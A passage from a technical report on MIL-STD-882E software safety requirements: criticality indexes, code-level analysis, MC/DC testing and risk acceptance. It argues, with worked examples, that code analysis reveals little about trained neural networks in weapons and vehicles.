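Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend adding three columns to the worksheet without changing how engineers calculate the index. The first column records whether the function needs special scrutiny. The function gets one point if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they use only a sample of the cases it could meet. It needs special scrutiny if it gets either point. The robot's network would probably get both, because its developers trained it on synthetic images that cannot cover every scene it might encounter.

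In the second column, developers explain whether the function needs machine learning. If they already know every possible input and the correct output for each, they can write ordinary code instead. In the third, they justify the function's autonomy by explaining whether a person or conventional technology could check its decisions. If neither could, the developers should document the weaknesses of the technique and where the training data came from.

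### An objection: two meanings of risk

One objection to leaving likelihood out of the index is that the standard now uses "risk" in two incompatible ways, one for hardware and one for software. Hegna (2019), a retired safety and reliability engineer, made this argument in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, a memoir that was not peer reviewed and that he described as "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy".

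He called the first meaning statistical risk. It treats accidents as random events that happen at some average rate, each causing some loss. The risk is the rate multiplied by the average loss:

risk = accidents per year × average loss per accident

For example, if a winch fails 0.004 times a year and each failure costs $5 million on average, the risk is $20,000 a year. If a pump fails 0.1 times a year at an average cost of $100,000, its risk is $10,000 a year. The winch is the bigger problem, and the two together cost an average of $30,000 a year. Hegna regarded the standard's risk matrix as a rough version of this calculation.

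He called the second meaning developmental risk, or design risk. It also considers severity, but replaces the accident rate with the software's degree of control. Hegna objected that the degree of control correlates poorly with the accident rate, because a function with a lot of control may run only rarely. An engineer who learns that a braking function has an index of 1 cannot tell whether it is more dangerous than the winch, or add its risk to the $30,000.

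Hegna wanted the department to add a statistical method for software. Testers would run the software in randomly chosen situations that reflect how people use it. If it passed every test, they could calculate an upper limit on the proportion of situations in which it fails. Multiplying that limit by how often those situations arise would give an upper limit on the accident rate, which engineers could compare with the rate for hardware.

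For N tests without a failure, his limit is:

1 − (1/2)^(1/N)

After 1,000 successful tests, this limit is about 0.0007, or seven failures in 10,000 situations. The limit has only 50% confidence, so software with exactly that failure rate would have an even chance of passing all the tests. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 693,000 successful tests at 50% confidence, or about 3 million at 95%. The tests would also have to represent real use, which is difficult for a robot that may meet any kind of street or weather.

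The Department of Defense had already answered part of this objection in the 2012 text. Section 4.4.2 states that the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk", although it resembles the risk matrix. The standard defines risk the same way for hardware and software, and the index only determines the minimum work needed to assess the software's contribution to that risk.

This answers the claim that the index is a second kind of risk. The proper comparison for the risk of a winch accident is the risk of a collision, not the index of a braking function. Hegna also acknowledged that hardware risks are not always easy to compare, because programs can measure exposure in different units.

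The risk of a collision depends partly on how often the software fails, but the standard has no method for turning completed analysis and tests into a probability of failure. Engineers must use judgement, and they could assign different risk levels to two programs with the same test results.

The index does determine a risk level in one case. If a program does not complete the work required for an index of 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, without estimating how likely a mishap is. Hegna's objection is strongest here, because this "High" is based on control, severity and missing work, whereas the winch's risk level is based on severity and probability.

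## What code analysis the highest index requires, and what follows if it is not done

The criticality index sets the minimum analysis and testing for a software function, known as its level of rigor (LOR). The Department of Defense lists the tasks just below the criticality matrix, in the binding part of MIL-STD-882E:

| Index | What the program must analyse | What the program must test |
|---|---|---|
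| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 4 | Nothing | Safety-specific testing |
| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have assessed the function as "Not Safety" | Nothing |

Requirements state what the software must do. The architecture divides the software into parts and connects them, the design specifies how each part works, and the code is what the programmers write. Only index 1 requires the analysis to extend to the code. In the truck example, the braking model needs code analysis in designs 1 and 2 but not in design 3.

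The binding text requires "analysis" of the code. Code walkthroughs, code reviews and independent code reviews appear only in Appendix B, in a list of tasks for programs to consider. A contractor whose contract adds nothing to the standard could run an automated tool over the code and argue that this was analysis, even if nobody had read the code. The binding text also lets programmers analyse their own work.

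A presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) pointed out that the task table gives no details of the tasks or the evidence they should produce. The Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook has the details, but not in one place. The difficulty was getting the department's buyers and their software developers to specify what they would do.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities wrote their implementation guide to solve this problem, and the joint weapon safety review boards endorsed it on 29 June 2016. Revision B, from March 2018, appears to be the latest. It revises the section on code analysis, following a Navy-initiated review by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

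### How code-level safety analysis works

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities make code-level safety analysis the ninth of 13 process tasks. Before it starts, engineers check that they can trace each safety requirement from the hazard to the design and the code, and back again. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Choose the functions to analyse, which are those with an index of 1.
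2. Find the software modules that carry out those functions, and tag them.
3. Set objectives with the help of experts on the subject. The objectives might include checking the equations, the handling of faults or the effects of unusual inputs. The way people will use the system determines which values and data ranges to consider.
4. Hold the review and answer a set of questions about the code.
5. Record every error and send it to the development team. This includes errors the analysts happen to notice in other safety-significant code.

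The guide has 16 example questions for the fourth step. The main ones are:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Have the programmers interpreted and coded the requirements correctly? Are the timing and sequence right? Is the logic accurate and as simple as necessary? |
| Inputs and faults | Does the code account for all normal and abnormal inputs? Does it handle faults and exceptions adequately? |
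| Unwanted code | Does the code contain dead or unused code, or unintended functionality? |
| Shared data | Can processes that run at the same time interfere with each other? Could corrupted data lead to a wrong decision? |
| Boundaries | Do the module's interfaces match those of other modules? Is safety code separate from other code where it needs to be? |

Dead code is code that the program never runs or whose results it never uses. It may do no harm today, but a later change could bring it into use before anyone has tested it. Unintended functionality is anything the code can do that is not in the requirements, such as a leftover test command that still opens a valve.

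Most of these questions involve comparing the code with something else, usually a written requirement. This is a problem for a trained model, which has no written rules to compare. Relying on requirements also limits the analysis of ordinary code. According to the Joint Services authorities, poor or missing requirements are the main cause of software defects, and an analyst who checks code against a wrong requirement may find that the two match. This is one reason to analyse the requirements first.

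### An example: the weapon timer

Reading the code can reveal flaws such as the one in Whitford's weapon timer, which blocks firing for 20 seconds after an operator commands an inhibit. If nothing else would prevent the weapon from firing and an accidental shot could kill someone, the timer function has an index of 1. The details below are invented to fit his description.

The analysts find three modules. The first receives the operator's command, sets a stored value to "inhibited" and starts the timer. The second runs when the timer expires and changes the value to "not inhibited". The third checks the value before the weapon can fire.

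The analysts make shared data one of their objectives because two modules can change the same value. They also learn that crews often repeat the command before the 20 seconds are over.

They then read the second module line by line. It checks that the time has run out and then changes the value. If a new command arrives between these two steps, the first module sets the value to "inhibited" and starts a new timer. The second module then resumes and removes the inhibit.

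This is a data race, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. The guide has a question about data races, and its questions on timing and concurrent processing could also lead the analysts to this error. The programmers can fix it by making the check and the change a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Testing could easily miss this defect. If the gap between the two steps lasts a thousandth of a second, and testers send the second command at a random moment during the 20 seconds, only one test in 20,000 will hit the gap on average. They would need about 13,900 tests for an even chance of seeing the failure.

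### Who does what at each level

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities also provide a table of preferred activities, with the people responsible and the levels that need each one. These are the main activities for coding and for testing the structure of the code:

| Activity | Index | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the code against a coding standard | Any | Programmers, with safety and quality engineers |
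| Mark each safety-significant module with its criticality | 1 to 4 | Programmers, with safety engineers |
| Test each unit of code separately | 1 to 4 | Programmers |
| Trace the code to the safety requirements | 1 to 3 | Design architect and programmers, with safety engineers |
| Take part in the acceptance review of the code | 1 to 3 | Safety engineers, with programmers and testers |
| Walk through and analyse the code in detail | 1 | Design architect, programmers and safety engineers |
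| Inspect the code in detail for ways it could contribute to faults | 1 | Development team, testers and safety engineers |
| Review the code independently | Only if the customer or contract requires it | Independent engineers |
| Write tests that run every statement | 1 to 3 | Testers, with the design architect and safety engineers |
| Write tests that meet condition/decision coverage | 1 and 2 | Testers, designers and safety engineers |
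| Write tests that meet modified condition/decision coverage | 1 | Testers, with the design architect and safety engineers |

Two design activities also apply only to index 1. Engineers follow every safety-related path through the software to check that it leads to the right outcome, and confirm that every variable and functional statement in the safety-critical modules has a predefined behaviour.

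Under this scheme, programmers still check code with an index of 2 against a coding standard and trace it to the safety requirements, and safety engineers take part in its acceptance review. But the code does not get the detailed walkthrough and inspection, which are most likely to find a subtle error such as the one in the weapon timer.

Even for index 1, an independent code review is optional. A program office that wants people from outside the development team to read the code must ask for it, preferably in the contract so that bidders can include the cost.

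### Modified condition/decision coverage

The last three activities in the table measure how thoroughly tests exercise the code. They differ in how they treat decisions (points where the program can take more than one path) and the conditions that make up those decisions.

In truck design 3, the brake controller carries out the model's request if the radar or the laser also reports an obstacle. The decision has three conditions:

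brake if request AND (radar OR laser)

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line of code. One test in which the controller brakes may be enough for this decision. Condition/decision coverage requires each condition, and the decision as a whole, to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Two tests can achieve this, one with all three conditions true and another with all three false.

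Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests:

| Test | Request | Radar | Laser | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the request, and the outcome changes, so the request affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the radar, and tests 3 and 4 for the laser. Three tests would not be enough, because each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition, and three such pairs involve at least four tests.

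Suppose the programmer types AND instead of OR, so the controller brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle. The two tests for condition/decision coverage would still pass, since the faulty code brakes when every condition is true and does not brake when every condition is false. Tests 1 and 4 would fail, because only one sensor reports an obstacle in each and the faulty code does not brake.

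MC/DC is far cheaper than trying every combination. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but needs as few as 11 tests.

MC/DC covers only the conditions that are in the code. If the controller should also ignore the radar during its self-test, and the programmer forgot to include that condition, the four tests would still achieve full coverage. They would also miss a data race unless the timing happened to trigger it. Testers therefore also need to write tests from the requirements, and MC/DC does not replace reading the code.

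### How many defects inspection finds

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that people who inspect code find many of its defects, but far from all. *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), an early study by Michael Fagan of IBM, reports that inspections of one business program's design and code found 82% of the errors discovered through testing and six months of use.

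That was a single program, and later results varied widely. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. It also reports that reviewers who read from a particular perspective, such as a tester's, catch 35% more defects than reviewers without specific directions. This supports the guide's advice to set objectives before the review.

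Static analysis tools examine code automatically without running it. They are easy to run repeatedly, but they mostly look for known patterns of error and have no information about what the software is supposed to do. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three such tools on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs. Together the tools found 27, or about 5%.

This result probably understates the tools' value, because developers may already have used similar ones to remove easy errors. Java projects also differ from weapon software, and some specialised tools can prove that a program is free of certain errors, such as division by zero. But the result is a good reason not to accept a tool's report as the only code analysis for an index 1 function.

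Inspection by people costs much more. As an invented example, suppose four people together inspect 100 lines an hour, and each spends an hour preparing for every hour of inspection. A function with 5,000 lines of code would take 400 person-hours, or ten weeks for one person, before anyone fixed a defect. The real cost depends on the code and the people. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than software with low dependability, but that figure covers all the extra work, not just inspection.

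Inspecting a short function such as the weapon timer takes little work compared with the possible loss. Inspection takes much more work in a large program where safety code is mixed with other code. The Joint Services authorities advise developers to separate highly critical functions from the rest of the design, which reduces the amount of code that needs the most laborious analysis.

### What happens if the work is missing

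If a program does not complete the tasks for an index 1 function, it must record the resulting contribution to system risk as High. The program manager, the government official who runs the program, must decide whether to pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept a High risk. The Department of Defense requires the manager to document this decision.

The rule applies if the tasks are "unspecified or incomplete", so a program cannot avoid it by leaving code analysis out of the contract. Even if the contractor did everything it agreed to do, the government would still have a High risk to deal with.

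The same rule applies to the lower indexes. Missing work is a Serious risk for index 2, a Medium risk for index 3 and a Low risk for index 4.

Leaving required work undone can lead to a higher risk level than finding a defect. In truck design 2, the braking model has an index of 1 and one independent safeguard, the radar unit. If nobody analyses the model's code, its contribution to risk is High. Suppose instead that the program completes all the tasks and finds a defect that could cause a fatal collision if the radar also fails. Under the example criteria in Appendix B, a defect with one remaining safeguard is a Serious risk.

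This is a sensible precaution. Engineers who know about a defect can check whether the radar would catch it, but if they have not examined the code, they may not know which failures the radar needs to catch. The rule also gives programs a reason to look for defects, since finding one in this case leads to a lower risk level than not looking.

But under this rule, partial work does not lower the risk level. If a contract requires MC/DC, a program that completes every task except that one is rated High, the same as a program that does nothing. Once a program manager has decided to seek acceptance of a High risk, the rule provides no further reason to complete the remaining tasks. The official who has to accept the risk may still want them done, because a High rating could mean either a small gap in testing or code that nobody has examined.

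Completing the tasks does not guarantee a lower risk. The results become evidence for the risk assessment, and a defect that could directly cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap remains a High risk under the Appendix B criteria until someone fixes it.

The binding text also does not define when a code analysis is complete. One developer might spend weeks on the 16 questions and another an afternoon, and both could claim to have finished. The Joint Services guide lists the evidence that each activity should produce, such as the results of a code-level review, so the program office can inspect that evidence before it agrees that the work is complete.

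### Who may accept a High risk

Department policy assigns the decision to different officials according to the risk level. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), also known as Instruction 5000.88, gives these authorities:

| Index of the function with missing work | Recorded risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Component acquisition executive, or the Defense Acquisition Executive |
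| 2 | Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer |
| 3 | Medium | Program manager |
| 4 | Low | Program manager |

A component acquisition executive is the senior official responsible for buying systems in a military department or other part of the Department of Defense. A program executive officer ranks between this official and the program manager, and usually oversees several related programs.

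The program manager can therefore accept the risk of missing work for index 3 and 4 functions, but not for index 1 or 2. This limit matters because the program manager is responsible for the budget and schedule, and skipping the analysis would help with both. The user representative must also concur, as with any other High or Serious risk.

The 2012 standard refers readers to an older instruction, 5000.02, for the names of these officials. That instruction, quoted in a presentation published by NDIA, had the same three levels of authority. The 2023 edition refers more generally to the applicable instructions in the 5000 series, according to GlobalSpec.

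The rule that risk must be accepted before exposure also applies to tests. If soldiers will stand near a prototype truck before anyone has analysed its index 1 braking code, the program must have the risk accepted before the test. It may need another acceptance before fielding the truck, because the Department of Defense recognises that one system may require several during its life.

The program must also document each decision to accept a risk in its hazard tracking system, and the government must keep the supporting documents for the life of the system. Under Instruction 5000.88, the program manager must report these decisions at technical reviews. Acquisition program reviews and fielding decisions must also address the status of every High and Serious risk.

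The Joint Services authorities advise engineers to assess every proposed change to the software and revisit any accepted risks it affects. The modified function then needs analysis and testing at its assigned level of rigor. A program that updates an index 1 function every month could therefore have to choose each month between analysing the new code and accepting the risk of not doing so.

### Tailoring and review boards

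Programs can adapt these rules in two ways, each with its own approval process. The first is to replace the standard's tables with a formally approved version.

The Arnold complex, an Air Force test centre, has done this. The Department of the Air Force reduced the four sets of analysis and testing tasks to three:

| Risk level | Tasks at the Arnold complex | Matching index in the standard |
|---|---|---|
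| High | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | 1 and 2 |
| Medium | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | 3 |
| Low | Safety testing | 4 |

The last column follows from the supplement's instruction to treat a Serious software risk as High. The standard links index 2 to Serious risk, so index 2 software at Arnold also needs code analysis, a stricter requirement than the standard's own.

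But the commander of the Arnold complex may accept a High risk without coordinating with anyone outside the complex, although two higher safety offices must receive notice within five government working days. The complex must review High risks every year or when it modifies the system. More of the complex's software needs code analysis, but if the analysis is not done, the commander can accept the risk without asking an acquisition executive.

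The second kind of tailoring changes the detailed activities in the Joint Services guide but not the standard's tables. The buyer and the developer can agree on this between themselves. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend changing which levels an activity applies to rather than its wording, unless special circumstances justify rewording it. They also require a documented reason.

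For example, a program could drop MC/DC for index 1 if both sides agreed that other tests were adequate. It could not drop code analysis altogether by the same agreement, because the standard requires it. In cases between these two, the buyer has to judge whether the remaining activities still meet the standard's intent.

Safety review boards provide another check, especially for weapons. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* lists the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and the Air Force's boards for non-nuclear munitions and directed energy weapons. It also lists the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, which review the software safety of joint programs.

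The Joint Services guide recommends involving the service review authorities when the buyer first plans the safety program. They can then object to a plan that lacks code analysis while adding it is still fairly cheap, before the developer has written the software. Instruction 5000.88 does not list these review authorities among those that accept risk, so a favourable review does not replace the acquisition executive's decision.

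### Whether the standard forbids fielding

Section 4.4.3 of MIL-STD-882E states that the program "shall" perform the tasks for each index, and the next paragraph explains how to record the risk if the program has not performed them.

The second paragraph requires the program manager to choose between paying for code analysis of index 1 software and seeking acceptance of the risk, so the first paragraph is probably not an absolute ban on fielding such software without the analysis. The first paragraph does bind a contractor whose contract cites the standard, and the contractor cannot decide by itself to skip the work.

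The standard's definition of acceptable risk supports the second reading. Risk is acceptable if the appropriate official is willing to accept it without further mitigation. The Department of Defense sets no level above which the official must refuse, so even a High risk of a Catastrophic mishap can be acceptable.

This flexibility lets the official weigh the danger of a software failure against the danger of delay, which an absolute ban would prevent. A commander might need a system to protect troops from an immediate threat, and waiting months for code analysis could lead to more deaths than a software failure would. The department is unlikely to give up the procedure soon, since the working group that looked for a replacement for MIL-STD-882E included a formal risk acceptance requirement in its essential criteria (NDIA, 2023).

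If acquisition executives accept every High risk submitted to them, the procedure adds paperwork and delay but does little to make programs analyse their code. The proportion of requests that executives refuse, or approve only after more work, would be a useful measure of the rule's influence on programs.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a program can field an index 1 function without analysing its code, but it must record a High risk, obtain the agreement of the users' representative, and have a senior official accept the risk.

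## Why code analysis says little about a trained model

The code analysis required for an index 1 function assumes that a programmer wrote down the function's logic, which no one does for a trained model.

### The parts of a machine-learned function

Suppose a truck needs a function that takes a camera image and reports whether there is a person in it. A machine-learned version has four parts:

| Part | What it is | What reviewers can find by reading it |
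|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images that people have labelled "person" or "no person" | Wrong labels and missing kinds of scene |
| Training code | A program that adjusts the weights until the model's answers match most of the labels | Programming errors that spoil the weights or the accuracy figures |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Usually very little about what the model will do |
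| Running program | A short program that combines the weights with each new image | Ordinary programming errors |

Only the weights and the running program go into the truck. The program multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. It then does the same with those totals, layer after layer, until it reaches an answer. With different weights, the same program could recognise tanks or handwriting. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, described a network's layers as a generic execution layer because training implements the function.

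*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) also notes that data essentially determine the behaviour of a machine-learned component, whereas instructions do so in ordinary software. A specification must therefore cover the data and the learning process as well as the code, as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) concluded.

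Reviewers can usefully read the training code like any other program. They might find a mistake that puts some of the training images into the test set, for example, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. But the training code runs on the developer's computers, and the criticality index applies to functions of the fielded system, so a contractor might argue that the training code needs no analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam listed how much rigor training code needs among the questions that the Navy's weapon safety organisation still had to answer.

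Correct training code can still produce a bad model, because training fits the weights to the examples, which does not guarantee the right answer for any other image. According to Salay and colleagues, training a powerful model twice on the same data may produce different weights, and a slightly different training set can change the model's internal structure arbitrarily. Even if engineers managed to understand one set of weights, they might have to start again after the next update.

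Many faults are in the data, so reading the code would not reveal them. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, gave the example of a weapon that navigates by recognising landmarks. Someone labels a turning point as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres high, and the weapon flies into the ground. They also reproduced a list of 31 root causes of failure in systems with machine learning, 11 of which are problems with the training data or with how developers collected and checked it.

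### The 16 code questions applied to an image network

The table below applies the 16 code-analysis questions from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities to a network that detects people, including its weights and the program that runs it. The answers are inferences from how such a network works.

| Question | Can reviewers answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the module header identify the code? | Yes | The program has a header, and a version number and checksum can identify the weights |
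| Are the timing and sequence right? | Yes | A typical network does the same calculations for every image, so engineers can check their order and time them |
| Are variables and files protected? | Yes | Reviewers can check that nothing else is able to change the weights |
| Does concurrent processing affect the code? | Yes | The program shows which processes run at the same time |
| Do safety functions run on multi-core processors? | Yes | The design of the computer settles this |
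| Could data races corrupt critical data? | Yes | Reviewers can check whether the camera could overwrite an image that the network is still using |
| Could processes that wait for each other freeze the software? | Yes | Reviewers can trace which process waits for which |
| Are the interfaces with other code compatible? | Yes | Reviewers can compare the image format that the network needs with the one that the camera supplies |
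| Is the code separate from non-safety code where necessary? | Yes | The program can run in its own protected part of the computer |
| Is the logic accurate and as simple as necessary? | Only in form | The arithmetic is simple and accurate whatever the weights are |
| Does the code account for all normal and abnormal inputs? | Only in form | The network gives an answer for every image, even random dots |
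| Does the code handle faults and exceptions? | Only in form | The program can report a missing image, but a wrong answer triggers no error |
| Could corrupted data lead to wrong decisions? | Only in form | It could, but reviewers cannot tell which changes to an image would matter |
| Have the programmers coded the intended function correctly? | No | Nobody coded the function |
| Have they interpreted and coded the requirements correctly? | No | There is no complete definition of a person to compare with the weights |
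| Is there dead code or unintended functionality? | No | Reviewers can find dead code in the program, but not unintended behaviour in the weights |

Reviewers can properly answer nine of the 16 questions, and those answers are useful. Suppose the developers trained the network on images that store red before blue, but the truck's camera stores blue before red. The network would then receive images with red and blue swapped. A reviewer could find the mismatch by comparing two lines of code. Testers might miss it if the network still recognised most people.

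Four more questions have answers, but the answers would be the same for an excellent network and a useless one. One example is whether corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, reports that a small change to a network's input can have a large effect on its output. An attacker can design a change that people cannot see. The answer is therefore yes for almost any image network, so it doesn't help an engineer protect this one.

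The last three questions matter most for safety because they concern what the function decides. Two of them require a specification, and a complete one may not exist. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tried to write rules for recognising a pedestrian. One rule is that an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian, but this leaves out someone in a wheelchair. Another is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but so is a dog. The first rule identifies some pedestrians and the second excludes some objects, but many images show objects that are under 8 feet tall and don't fit the first description, so the two rules can't classify them.

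A training set cannot replace the missing specification because it covers only the images it contains, while a rule such as "less than 8 feet tall" applies to every image the truck could encounter.

Unintended functionality is also hard to find. If most training images of people also show a pavement, the network may learn to respond to pavements. No line of code refers to pavements, so a reviewer reading the code would not notice this.

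### The same code with two different functions

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why reading the code is not enough. In this invented example, a launcher has two tubes and should allow firing only if the operator has selected exactly one of them. The inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for a selected tube and 0 otherwise. The network calculates:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

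output = h1 − 2 × h2

An output of 1 allows firing. This function is called exclusive-or, because the output is 1 when one input is 1 but not when both are. Now suppose training had produced a weight of 1 instead of 2 in the last line:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output with a weight of 2 | Output with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
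| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second version computes inclusive-or, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it would allow firing with both tubes selected. The running program reads its weights from a file, so its code is identical in both versions.

Coverage measures may not reveal the difference. A programmer would normally write max(0, z) as one shared routine that returns z if z is greater than zero and zero otherwise. The test (0, 0) calls this routine with 0 and −1, and it returns zero both times. The test (1, 0) calls it with 1 and 0, and it returns 1 and 0. Together, the two tests run every line and take both paths. Because the routine's only decision has a single condition, they also achieve MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure for index 1 software.

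Both versions of the network pass both tests. Only the test (1, 1) shows that the second version is wrong, and full code coverage does not require that test.

If the programmer had written a separate routine for h2, full coverage would require a test in which h2 is greater than zero, and the only such input is (1, 1). Salay and Czarnecki noted that researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks that count individual units in a similar way. Unlike ordinary coverage, which examines only the program, those measures examine the network's calculations, which depend on the weights.

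Reviewers have the same problem as testers. However skilled they are, if they see only the code, they must reach the same verdict on both versions, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

Reviewers who also see this network's weights can do much better. It has only nine, counting the constants, and anyone can use them to fill in the table above. An image network is harder to review partly because it has so many more weights and possible inputs.

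### How large the numbers become

Four tests cover every possible input to the launcher network. A small greyscale image, 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can have 256 levels of grey, the number of possible images is:

256^784 = 2^6272 ≈ 10^1888

At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10^1879 seconds. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

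This number overstates the task, because nearly all of these images are meaningless noise. But even if only one in 10^1000 showed a realistic scene, about 10^888 would still need testing. A truck's camera also produces far larger images, usually in colour.

Ordinary software can also have too many inputs to test. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Unlike with a trained model, though, engineers can usually tell from the code how to group them. In truck design 2, the radar unit brakes for any obstacle within 30 metres. An engineer who reads that rule can test a few distances on each side of 30 metres and be fairly confident about the rest.

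A network has far more boundaries. Each unit that replaces negative totals with zero divides the possible images into two groups, which the network handles with different formulas. A small network with 100 of these units can have up to 2^100 groups, or about 10^30. Engineers cannot test an image from every group, and the groups have no obvious meaning such as "people in the rain".

The number of weights also grows quickly. The last column below shows how long it would take to read all of them at one a second, without a break:

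| Network | Weights | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher example | 9 | 9 seconds |
| A network with 100 units and one output, for 28 by 28 images | 78,601 | 22 hours |
| ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network from 2015 | About 25 million | About 10 months |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 175 billion | About 5,500 years |

GPT-3 is an old model, but its size is not unusual. The National Academies describe deep neural networks in general as having billions of parameters, mostly weights.

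A single weight means very little on its own, so reading the weights faster would not solve the problem. In ordinary braking code, the number 30 might be a distance in metres, and an engineer can judge whether it is long enough. In an image network, a weight of 0.37 might connect one pixel to one of many units, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights. The National Academies concluded that an auditor cannot assess whether a model is safe or reliable simply by looking at its code.

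### Is full index 1 work impossible?

Nagy and Sivapragasam went further, writing that it would "likely be impossible" to complete all the required tasks for a machine-learned function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap. In software control category 1 or 2, such a function has a software criticality index of 1 and needs code analysis and MC/DC or equivalent testing. They argued that current methods cannot analyse a trained model in this way, and that testing every input would take too long even for small systems.

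This is an argument that was not tested by having a team of reviewers analyze a network and measuring how far they got.

Nagy and Miller similarly concluded that code review is impractical for advanced machine learning because the mathematics is complex. This adds little independent support, since Bruce Nagy wrote both papers with different colleagues. The reason is also not quite right, because a typical image network mostly multiplies and adds, which is simpler mathematics than a lot of navigation software uses. The complexity comes from the number of weights and how they interact.

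MIL-STD-882E treats weights as data, so a contractor could argue that the "code" is just the running program. Reviewers could read that program in an afternoon, and testers could achieve MC/DC with a few images. Under that definition, index 1 work is easy for a neural network, but reviewers and testers would learn almost nothing about whether the network will recognise a person.

If the analysis must instead explain how the function reaches its decisions, it is probably impossible for a large image network with today's methods. This second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the index applies to the whole function and most of the function is in the weights. The Joint Services guide also calls for engineers to confirm that every variable in a safety-critical module has a predefined behaviour, but nobody defines the behaviour of a weight before training.

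In 2021 the Navy had not settled what architecture, design or code analysis would mean for a network that its own developer barely understands. Nagy and Sivapragasam listed this as an open question. A program office should therefore agree with the contractor on what these analyses mean before work starts. Otherwise the contractor may report that the code analysis is complete while the safety engineers believe that a High risk is still outstanding.

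Research on cars gives more systematic evidence. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, also requires more rigorous work for more dangerous functions. Salay and colleagues examined the 34 techniques it lists for designing, writing and testing individual software units, and found that about 40% did not apply to machine-learned components at all. One was a ban on using the same variable name twice, which makes no sense for a set of weights. Many of those that did apply were tests that do not examine how the software works inside.

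Salay and Czarnecki then separated the effect of an unreadable model from the effect of a missing specification. They counted how many verification and testing methods remained usable in each case, giving more weight to those that the standard recommends most strongly:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the model, but there is no specification | 50% | 52% |
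| There is a specification, but people cannot read the model | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking the design and implementation, for example through walkthroughs and inspections. About three quarters of these methods cannot be used on a model that people cannot read, but testing is hardly affected. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used.

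A network that detects people usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but it cannot score higher than either row, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain.

The researchers based these percentages on their judgement of each method, not on attempts to use it, and the list of methods in ISO 26262 differs from the one in the Joint Services guide. But the percentages support a more limited version of Nagy and Sivapragasam's claim: for a large image network, much of the required work either cannot be done or loses its purpose.

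### Models that people can read

Their claim is too broad if it covers all machine learning, because people can read some trained models. Delseny and colleagues describe linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, as easily interpretable.

Suppose a linear model decides when the truck should brake for a stationary obstacle. It uses the truck's speed in metres per second and the distance to the obstacle in metres, both from reliable sensors. Training on invented data produces this rule:

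brake if 0.8 × speed − 0.3 × distance + 2 > 0

The truck slows by 5 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is the speed squared, divided by 10. An engineer can compare the two:

| Speed | Distance at which the model brakes | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 46.7 m | 22.5 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 73.3 m | 62.5 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 86.7 m | 90 m |

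The model brakes too late at speeds above about 29 metres per second. At 30, the truck would still be moving at nearly 6 metres per second when it hit the obstacle. The training data may have included no trucks going that fast. A test programme limited to ordinary convoy speeds would have missed the problem, but an analyst can find it in a few minutes by reading the weights.

This braking function could have an index of 1, and engineers could analyse it as thoroughly as any handwritten formula. They have three numbers to examine, each with a clear role, and the laws of motion provide a specification.

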